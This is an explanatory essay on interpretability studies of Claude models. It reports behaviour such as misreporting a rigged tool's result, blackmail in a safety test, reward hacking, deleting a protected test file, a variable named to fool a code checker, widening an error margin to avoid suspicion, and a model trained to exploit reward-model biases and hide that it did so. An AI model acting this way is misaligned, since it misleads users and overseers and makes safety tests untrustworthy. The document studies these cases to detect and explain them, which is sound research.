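The representation of Russian may also have accompanied the choice of language without causing it, like the representation of "Spanish" in the earlier J-space experiment. A direct test would be to subtract the representation of Russian from the activations at the user's message and sample new replies.

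### Working out 24 and writing 48

During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes reached one answer in its reasoning and repeatedly wrote another, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle, S, and arrives at

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

The area is therefore 24. The model calculates this several times but keeps writing 48. It corrects the mistake and then makes it again, and its text becomes more agitated. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later attributes the error to a demon. Features for panic and frustration were active in some episodes of this kind. The final reply multiplies correctly to get 24, then gives the area as 48.

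Anthropic had another Claude model summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and look for worrying behaviour. Answer thrashing was among the most common types it found.

The explanation in this case came from the training records. The problem's label wrongly gave 48 as the correct answer, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48 during reinforcement learning. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with incorrect labels.

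A wrong label could produce good arithmetic followed by a bad answer. If the label is 48 and the reward depends only on the final number, an attempt that works out 24 and then writes 48 scores higher than one that writes 24. Training would strengthen the habit of writing 48 at the end, and could leave the model's ability to multiply by −2 intact.

The alternative is that the model made an ordinary slip in its calculation. If so, 48 should first appear during the calculation. Anthropic computed an attribution graph for the answer "48" and traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. At one token of the problem, the free-text tool also produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model had recalled 48 before it started calculating.

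Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later examined the behaviour with an NLA. They present it as another case in which NLA descriptions helped trace an odd behaviour to its origin in the training data. But they say they already suspected memorised wrong answers, so the NLA supported an existing hypothesis. The NLA result also adds less than a result from a different kind of method would have, because the system card had already reported free-text descriptions of activations.

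The label probably explains the first "48" better than the later ones, because after several failed corrections the transcript contains many copies of the wrong number for the model to repeat. To separate these influences, an investigator could cut the transcript just before the first "48", sample many continuations, and then do the same after the fifth.

Two months after the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised its general explanation in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, to say that wrong labels were not always responsible. Mythos Preview also thrashed over things such as variable names in code, which suggests that any memorised sequence can set off the behaviour. Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in about 0.01 per cent of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. That was around 70 per cent less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate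 of about 0.03 per cent for the earlier model.

The revision barely weakens the explanation of the triangle example, where the wrong label is documented, but it leaves open another possible source of the number. A published solution might have given 48. The model could have memorised it in pretraining, and whoever wrote the label could have copied it. In that case, correcting the label would stop training from rewarding the mistake, but the model might still make it. Anthropic doesn't report retraining the model with the right label, or removing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model then settled on 24.

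### A tool that returned 492

Anthropic tests its models with an automated auditor, a language model that writes the user's messages and can invent tool results. In these tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when that output was wrong or surprising, and reported the expected result instead.

In the case that the researchers studied most closely, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which gave the user a false account of what the tool had returned. The system prompt, which Anthropic describes but hasn't published, said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons and told the model to report results accurately.

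When Anthropic first examined the activations, it found active features related to bugs and deception, so it began to investigate whether the model meant to deceive the user.

An attribution graph suggested a simpler explanation. The model had worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and features for "ends in 91" were active at that point. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its reply, it attended to both, but more strongly to its own earlier answer.

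Some invented numbers show how this could produce a false report without any plan. Suppose the earlier answer adds 5 to the score of 491, the tool's output adds 3 to the score of 492, and every other number scores too low to matter. The probability of 491 is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^3} \approx 0.88$$

The model would report 491 about seven times in eight, and nothing in the calculation refers to what the user knows or believes.

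The timing of the deception features helped explain them. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions mentioned deception and incorrectness at the token for the misreported answer, but not at the tokens before it. The model computes the activation at "491" only after it has chosen "491", so that activation can't have caused the choice. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

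The system card shows that a single description could easily lead to the opposite conclusion. On the token after "491", one description read "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response", which looks like evidence of a plan if one doesn't check where it came from. Another description from the same token mentioned "a subtly wrong answer", but 491 was the correct answer to the sum and was wrong only as a report of what the tool had returned.

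The researchers also let the model write the user's next message, and it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The system prompt had said that the user couldn't see the tool's output, so the doubt probably reflects the model's own information about the mismatch. A useful control would be to run the same conversation with a tool that did return 491. If the imagined user were just as suspicious, the lines would show only that models expect users to ask such questions.

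This evidence makes a plan to deceive less likely, but doesn't rule one out. The NLA may have missed it, and the attribution graph doesn't show why the model attended more to its own answer than to the tool's. In principle, a tendency to mislead could work by directing attention to the preferred number.

The graph also explains only why the model gave that number, not why it didn't mention the discrepancy it had apparently registered. The omission is more troubling, because a user who knew that the two results differed could have checked them. The model may have learned to give short, confident answers after a tool call, but neither account tests this.

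An investigator could test this explanation without activations. If the model tends to report an answer it has already computed over the tool's, it should report the tool's number accurately more often when the sum is too hard to do without the tool. The investigator could rig the tool in the same way for easy and hard sums and compare how often the model misreports the result. With activations, the investigator could also remove the "ends in 91" features from the problem's tokens and see whether the model switches to 492.

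Other misreported results may have different causes. When Claude Opus 4.5 ignored the invented search results in the earlier example, it seems to have interpreted them as an attempt to manipulate it, and it had no precomputed answer to use instead. A fix for one case might therefore not work for the other, even though the transcripts look alike.

### Comparing the evidence

The activations played a different part in each investigation:

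| Behaviour | Evidence from activations | Other evidence | Proposed origin in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong language | Early references to the language of the reply; a Russia feature | The champagne edit; faulty fine-tuning pairs | Translated prompts with untranslated replies |
| 48 instead of 24 | A "say 48" feature during the problem; free-text descriptions | The wrong reward label | The wrong label in this case; memorised sequences more generally |
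| 491 instead of 492 | Competing features for the two numbers; the timing of references to deception | The rigged tool; sampled user messages | None |

In the language-switching case, the activation readings helped the researchers decide what to look for. Anthropic could have searched for English prompts with foreign replies without reading any activations, but that search would also have returned legitimate translation exercises. The descriptions gave the researchers the further idea that the prompts themselves were translations. If they had not found the faulty data, however, they would have known only that the model tended to treat users as Russian, and not the cause.

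Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine a question to an activation oracle that would have led to the same observation. That seems too strong, since "What is the user's native language?" is a natural question to ask after a reply in Russian. Their better argument is that an unprompted reference to Russian is stronger evidence than the answer to a leading question.

In the triangle case, most of the explanation came from the training records, where the wrong label provided a likely source for the 48. A "say 48" feature can show that the model recalled a number, but not where it learned it. The label alone would not have shown whether the model recalled this particular 48 or miscalculated it, and the feature's activity during the problem helped to settle that.

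The investigation of the tool result relied almost entirely on activations, and the researchers could easily have misread them. If they had stopped at the deception features, they would have reported that the model lied on purpose. They found another source for the number in the graph, and the token-by-token readings showed that the references to deception came too late to have produced it. Knowing both the correct answer and the false one also helped them choose which features to compare. But they don't suggest why training left the model more inclined to use its own arithmetic than the tool's result. Anthropic could fix faulty fine-tuning pairs or a wrong label, but it isn't clear what to change here.

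All three investigations depended on access that only the developer had. Anthropic could run early versions of Opus 4.6, search its fine-tuning data, look up the label for a single maths problem and read the full system prompt. The released model may no longer show the behaviour that outsiders want to study. Anthropic also chose which investigations to publish, so these three cases don't show how often the same methods fail to produce a plausible explanation.

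Outsiders can still test some of the consequences through the Opus 4.6 API. They can supply a false tool result for an easy sum and for a hard one, and count how often the model reports each false result.

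## Inferring beliefs and emotions the model does not state

Anthropic could check its explanation of the Russian replies against the training data, but it has no comparable check for an emotion or an unstated belief, because nobody can observe these directly. Researchers can still change the conversation or the activations in ways that should strengthen or weaken the supposed state, and see whether the reading changes accordingly.

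### Whether the model thinks someone is testing it

The best-studied example is evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when this representation is active, its test results are misleading.

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns from emails that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair. The test is whether Claude will blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

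To measure this more systematically, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A second language model judged whether each description referred to a test, and the whole transcript was flagged if at least one did. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the judge agreed with their labels 97 per cent of the time.

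In ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, or 4 per cent. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA was probably picking up the subject rather than a suspicion of being tested. The researchers treated 4 per cent as the noise level. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. But 50 transcripts is a small sample, and the true noise level could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent, so a result just above 5 per cent is weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

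Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried to change the reading by steering the model. They built a direction from two matched prompts, only one of which described the model as undergoing testing. Adding this direction raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the share, even on multiple-choice tests where the model never mentioned being tested. But they steered at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may just have been describing the added direction.

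Changing the prompt avoids that problem. The researchers had Claude rewrite the questions in eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

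Rewriting an exam question also removes its exam format, which the NLA might mention even when the model doesn't suspect that it is being tested. The judge tried to distinguish mentions of the format from signs of suspicion, but the difference was small. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness of being tested (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions) and "Indian chemistry exam format" as only a description.

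### Why the percentages are only relative

The share of transcripts the method flags depends on how many tokens the researchers read, so a figure of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model suspected a test in 20 per cent of them. If each description had a 1 per cent chance of a positive judgement, reading 50 tokens per transcript would flag 39 per cent of transcripts and reading 100 would flag 63 per cent, with no change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

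The blackmail test shows how far off the absolute figure can be. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected any awareness of one. One reason is that the replies were thousands of tokens long and the written suspicion took up only a small part of them. If it filled 40 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60 per cent of the time. Sampling explains only part of the gap, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention a test, and the researchers don't know why.

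The system card for Opus 4.6 reports very high rates of unspoken awareness in a similar measurement on the same test, also with 50 random tokens per transcript. The two measurements used different judges, and perhaps different versions of the describing model. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead read the activations at a fixed position, the last token before each reply. It found signs of evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in automated audits, with another 9.4 per cent unclear. In real coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3 per cent. However, the audits involved much more dramatic situations than everyday coding, and Anthropic notes that real high-stakes conversations might produce more false alarms. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the NLA's descriptions.

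### Suppressing the representation

If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, removing the suspicion should make it behave worse. Anthropic tested this on Opus 4.6 by subtracting four directions related to evaluation awareness, one at a time. As controls, it subtracted directions built from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

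One of the four evaluation-awareness directions came from contrasting an AI in a simulated test conversation with an AI in an ordinary conversation. Subtracting it made the model moderately more likely to misbehave in automated audits, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests and harmful system prompts. The control directions had much smaller effects, so general disruption doesn't explain the change. But the other three evaluation-awareness directions also had much smaller effects, so it is less certain that the change came from awareness of a test rather than something else in that one contrast.

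Anthropic offers two interpretations. Claude may be more willing to help with misuse in the real world than in tests. Or Claude may recognise harmful requests partly by considering whether they are tests, in which case it would also do so with real ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results slightly favour the first interpretation. The real conversations they studied included some that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, and the NLA rarely found evaluation awareness in real use. Still, the NLA may not detect everything that the steering direction changes.

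In the blackmail test and two similar ones, misbehaviour stayed close to zero whichever direction Anthropic subtracted. This is only partly reassuring, because although steering nearly eliminated written suspicion in the blackmail test, the activation readings still showed a fairly high rate of unspoken awareness. Nobody has yet shown how Opus 4.6 would behave in that test if it had no suspicion at all.

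Sometimes the unstated belief is about a grader. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its script. The NLA described this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In another case, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify it, and about a tenth of the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader. Anthropic found no sparse autoencoder feature for grader awareness in that case, but trusted the descriptions because there were so many of them. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader caused either action.

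### When a representation counts as a belief

A representation of "this is a test" could be a belief, or it could be no more than an association with words that often appear in tests. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for telling the difference. They have in mind a general mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, which the model then uses in deciding what to write. The criteria also work reasonably well for a single belief:

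| Criterion | What it requires | How evaluation awareness does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Fairly well: readings are higher in tests than in real coding sessions |
| Coherence | Rewording leaves it the same, and negation reverses it | Open: "this is not a test" should lower the reading |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | Doubtful: different methods of reading it agree only weakly |
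| Use | The model relies on it when choosing its output | Partly: subtracting one direction of the four clearly changed behaviour |

A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes, built by Azaria and Mitchell, that seemed to detect whether a model treated a statement as true. The probes were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected something other than truth that correlated with it in simple sentences.

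Testing whether a model uses a belief is difficult because a belief doesn't lead to any particular action without a goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with accurate beliefs, but they act on them differently. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better, behave worse or carry on as before. If subtracting the representation doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still have the belief but no reason to act on it.

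Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. They say it confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't establish that any current model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets their criteria for belief, and think that talk of belief would then not be very useful.

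### Panic during answer thrashing

Emotions are harder to check than evaluation awareness. Researchers know which conversations are tests, but they have no independent record of when a model panics, if it ever does.

The panic and frustration features seen in some episodes of answer thrashing were also active in other situations. The frustration feature was active when Opus 4.6 was stuck on an integral and every method led back to *I* = *I*. The model wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then "This is amazing", so a reader of the transcript might have inferred a different emotion.

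The panic feature was active in many long chains of reasoning that showed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active for seemingly relevant reasons in about 0.5 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. Thrashing probably occurred in about 0.03 per cent of the model's training transcripts. Even if the feature was active whenever the model thrashed, thrashing would account for roughly 6 per cent of the episodes in which the feature appeared. The other episodes may have involved a similar state that never showed in the text, or the feature may respond to something more ordinary, such as a difficult problem.

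An example with invented numbers shows why an active feature can be weak evidence of a rare state. Suppose that a state like panic is present in 1 per cent of conversations. A feature is active in 90 per cent of those, and in 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 involve the state, and the feature is active in 90 of them. It is also active in 990 of the other 9,900. The chance that the state is present when the feature is active is therefore

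$$\frac{90}{90 + 990} \approx 0.083$$

The feature detects nine cases out of ten, but only about 8 per cent of its alarms are correct. Detecting every case would raise that share to only 9 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent.

The same feature's alarms are much more likely to be right in a conversation where the state was already likely. If the state were present in 30 per cent of thrashing episodes, and the feature's error rates stayed the same, 79 per cent of its alarms in those episodes would be right. But nobody knows the error rates of real emotion features, because measuring them would require conversations in which someone already knew whether the state was present.

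### Directions for 171 emotions

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking what an emotion representation does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

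The readings depend on what a message means, not just how it is worded. In a version of the Tylenol example, the "terrified" reading rises in the later layers when the dose is dangerous, even though the message differs from the safe version by only one digit.

The model's emotion representations are short-lived. At the end of a user's message, they mostly reflect the user's emotion. At the token just before Claude's reply, they reflect the tone of the coming reply, and readings there have a 0.87 correlation with readings in the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would track a character's emotion throughout a conversation, even when it wasn't relevant. They trained a classifier that did well on dialogues like its training data, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. The model may instead retrieve information about a character's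 emotion from earlier tokens when it is relevant.

The same directions are active for Claude, users and fictional characters, so a high "desperate" reading could mean that Claude is writing about a desperate person.

In eight test conversations, the "loving" reading rose substantially between the end of the user's message and the start of Claude's reply. It rose both for a user who was about to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep and for one who was only complaining about a boring sales report. A high "loving" reading just before a bedtime remark such as "get some rest" would therefore be normal for Claude and wouldn't explain the remark.

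### Desperation and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion directions affect behaviour by steering a model with them during a variant of the blackmail test. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model recognised the test so readily that it did not blackmail anyone.

In one scenario, the model used blackmail 22 per cent of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail substantially more common, and subtracting it made blackmail less common. Adding "calm" greatly reduced blackmail. The subtraction result is the better evidence of what caused the original blackmail. Before the model had written anything, the "desperate" reading was also higher on the prompt versions that led to the most blackmail.

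Subtracting "calm" made blackmail more common, but at the strongest setting the model often told the whole company about the affair instead of threatening Kyle in private. This didn't count as blackmail, so anyone who looked only at the blackmail rate could have mistaken the change for an improvement.

*Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) traces emotional expression in models to particular neurons and attention heads, and confirms their role by ablating and strengthening them. The input texts contained no emotion words, so differences in wording couldn't account for the differences in activations. Adjusting these components produced the intended emotion in 99.65 per cent of test replies. This controls how a reply sounds, but a model can still do something drastic while sounding calm.

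### Desperation, or a lack of options?

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) doubts that the directions represent emotions. Stories about desperate characters are usually also about people running out of options, so a direction built from these stories might represent that situation, with "desperate" being the closest emotion word. If so, the model would turn to blackmail because people with no options left often do extreme things in its training texts.

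Part of the evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' own experiments on reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Adding "desperate" made the model cheat more, but its text showed no desperation. Subtracting "calm" also made it cheat more, but this time its text included outbursts in capital letters and open statements that it was going to cheat. Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, the text should have sounded desperate in the first case too.

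In Mythos Preview, directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and directions for negative emotions made them less likely. Yet "desperate" readings rose before some cases of cheating. When the model tried to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved, its "desperate" reading climbed until it settled for a trivial special case. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented a final proof that was wrong. Peiris thinks all of this happens because the model continues in whatever way suits its current situation.

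These findings don't rule out the emotional interpretation. People can act out of desperation while sounding composed, and can feel satisfied with a wrong proof if they haven't noticed the error. Fear often makes people cautious while desperation makes them reckless, so two negative emotions needn't have the same effect. Peiris replies that if every behaviour can be explained by its own emotion, the theory becomes hard to disprove. That is a fair objection, but it also applies to explanations based on the model's situation, since one can always describe a situation that fits what the model did.

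Peiris proposes a test using episodes Anthropic has already studied. In one, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to its task and widened its margin of error so its submission wouldn't look suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active, but Anthropic doesn't report the emotion readings. If those were flat, a monitor that looked only for emotions would miss this kind of concealment. Desperation could still be the right name for what drives other kinds of cheating.

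A more direct test would separate feeling desperate from having few options, which the original stories combined. Researchers could write some stories about people who calmly accept that they have one option left, and others about people who are desperate despite having plenty. If the "desperate" direction responded mainly to the first group, Peiris would probably be right.

### Functional states and felt experience

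Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on the model's representation of that emotion. Steering can test this dependence because it is causal. Whether the model feels anything is a separate question. The "desperate" direction is also active when the model reads about a desperate character in a story, so its activity alone does not show that the model feels desperate.

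Anthropic says it doesn't treat emotion readings as evidence about experience "in either direction". It adds that even if Claude's welfare does matter morally, it would probably be a mistake to interpret these readings like signs of emotion in a person. The readings lack the kind of theoretical support that leads some philosophers to take J-space seriously as evidence.

The model's own statements don't settle the question either. In an interview before its release, Opus 4.6 called answer thrashing a plausible candidate for a bad experience, because something overrides what the model has worked out and it can't act on what it knows. The argument is reasonable and can be judged on its merits, but it is weak as testimony because training shapes how Claude talks about itself. When Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos Preview's frequent remarks that it couldn't be sure about its own experiences,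 it often found training data about that uncertainty.

Readings of functional emotions can be useful even if the model feels nothing. In one session, a tool that Mythos Preview needed returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around this. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion during training to find badly framed tasks, and then fixed them.

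## Whether activation readings add to what the transcript shows

After reading hundreds of failed attempts to fix a broken tool, most people would guess that something like frustration was building up. An investigator may therefore learn nothing new from a "frustrated" reading, even if it is accurate. Several recent studies address this by comparing what a reader can work out with activation readings and from the transcript alone.

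### Prediction as a test of an explanation

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a behaviour, but they can test an explanation by checking its predictions, as when renaming the parameters of randomNum stopped Gemma's mistake about the function's range. By this standard, called counterfactual simulatability, a good explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes.

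A tool for reading activations also has to beat predictions made from the transcript alone. If a reader correctly predicts the effect of 73 out of 100 prompt edits from the transcript, and 75 when an NLA's descriptions are available too, the NLA should be credited only with the two additional correct predictions.

### How CHIVE produces test questions

CHIVE, the automated system for testing prompt edits, produces many questions that researchers can use for this comparison. Karvonen and colleagues mostly ran it on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them, and writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour. Another model applies this question to every later reply, so the definition stays the same throughout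 the investigation.

An investigating agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, samples new replies after each one and compares the rates. In one case, a model had turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The agent traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent replaced it with "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Finally, an independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard weak investigations. Each investigation for the test cost about $1.90 in API fees.

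The agent and the judge are both instances of Opus 4.6, so they may share blind spots. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, and use only the measured rates as ground truth. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought those edits were worth trying.

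Estimates from thirty replies are still imprecise. If the rate falls from 50 to 35 per cent, the 95 per cent interval extends about 25 points either side of that 15-point drop, so the true drop could be more than 30. The researchers had another agent repeat each edit from its description and kept the roughly 90 per cent of claims that this confirmed, which should have removed some of the mistakes. They also excluded vague mechanisms and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

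### Three tools and no improvement

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools up to five times. With an activation oracle, it could ask a question about any stretch of the transcript. With an NLA or an SAE, it could choose up to 32 tokens at a time and receive the NLA's descriptions or the labels of the most active SAE features. It couldn't edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

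None of the tools helped. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors, and these are the AUROCs for the claims about Gemma:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

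The tools made little difference to Opus and GPT-5.5, while the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse.

The researchers tried hard to find a setting in which the tools would help. When they varied the number of consultations from two to ten and the number of tokens from 16 to 64, the change in Opus's AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Giving Opus the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering.

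### Why the gains were cancelled

The predictor did use the tools, and they sometimes helped. In the random-number case, Karvonen and colleagues report that the NLA's description included "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This made it easier to see that the parameter names had misled Gemma.

In another case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The code came from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, and the predictor at first attributed the mistake to the surrounding decompiler output. But the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation and never the decompiler, so the predictor dropped that explanation. This was correct, because Gemma made the same mistake when given the code alone.

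The NLA's descriptions could also mislead the predictor. When a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting for a different tool. The predictor leaned towards this explanation after reading the transcript, where the name appeared only as that default. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and after reading the NLA's descriptions, which were about famous streamers, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

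The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the predictor received an explicit statement of the cause in only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of these claims, but also for 30 per cent of the claims where the edit had no effect. Adding the clues to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated information the predictor already had from the transcript.

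When the NLA changed the predictor's answer, the new answer was usually that the edit wouldn't matter. Accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on the edits that didn't matter, but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on those that did. By these figures, overall accuracy fell from about 73 per cent to about 71. When the tools show no connection between a phrase and a behaviour, the predictor may treat that as evidence that there isn't one, even though the tools rarely reveal such connections when they exist.

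Karvonen and colleagues can't say whether better tools would solve the problem. The activations may contain the causal relationship in a form that current tools miss. Or they may not contain it, in which case an investigator would have to study the weights or trace the computation. Bazzani and Mossing raised the second possibility after their test with misleading hints.

### Whether the tools suggest better explanations

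People often defend these tools by arguing that investigators need them to come up with explanations, which can then be tested in other ways. To examine this claim, Karvonen and colleagues described Anthropic's published NLA cases to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, leaving out the causes, and asked for the five most likely explanations. Both models were trained before the NLA paper came out.

The models usually guessed the published cause. It was their first guess in all 20 attempts for the tool that returned 492, and always among their first three for answer thrashing. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 included translated prompts with untranslated replies among its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten attempts.

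The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which could have influenced what they included. An investigator would also have to choose which of the five guesses to pursue, and Opus 4.5 put the cause of the Russian replies first in only three of ten attempts. Early references to Russian in the activations could have moved that explanation up the list. However, the predictors also had to choose between explanations in the main test, and the tools didn't help them.

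### An audit of a model with a planted motive

NLAs did better in an auditing game that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted from earlier research. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score replies during reinforcement learning. Its pretraining text included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of all reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it did so.

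The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not only that the model had odd habits. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the NLA to the reply. Some of the descriptions labelled the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases".

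Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of audits, according to Anthropic's summary. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general, so it showed the separate habits but not what connected them.

The NLA's success depended on which layer it was trained on. It read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned several individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who knew nothing about the target could easily have chosen the later layer, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs for ordinary Claude models.

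The NLA's usefulness also depended on which training data the agents could search. Agents with access to only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the NLA gave them no advantage. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, and the NLA did help them. It didn't help either group much in finding more of the odd habits.

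Agents with an NLA did better than the comparison agents, but most audits with an NLA still failed. Anthropic calls the game a "toy model" of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

### How a planted motive differs from an ordinary quirk

An auditor can spot a reference to reward-model bias in the activations for a recipe by looking for ideas that don't belong, because nothing in the conversation is about reward models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this strategy also works for models trained to keep a secret word, but fails for most of the behaviours CHIVE finds. In the random-number case, the names "max" and "min" caused the behaviour, and they were already in the prompt. A description that mentions them doesn't show whether they mattered more than the rest of the code.

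Some natural quirks may resemble planted ones in this respect. The references to Russian in Claude's activations appeared before anything in the English message explained them. A reading of "late at night" from a chat at 8:30 in the morning would also be informative, if it wasn't a confabulation. A reading of "the user is tired" would add little if the user had just said so.

### Descriptions that draw on other knowledge

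Even a surprising description may come from the describing model's own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied Patchscopes and LIT, two older ways of turning activations into text. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, much as an activation oracle does.

Li and colleagues began with tasks that earlier researchers had used to evaluate such methods. For example, the describing model receives activations from a text that mentions the United States and has to name the country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT averaged 64 per cent accuracy, and the same model did equally well when it received the text and the question but no activations. With Ministral-8B, LIT scored 61 per cent and the text-only version 68. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers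 based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the tasks, so the describing model could succeed by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

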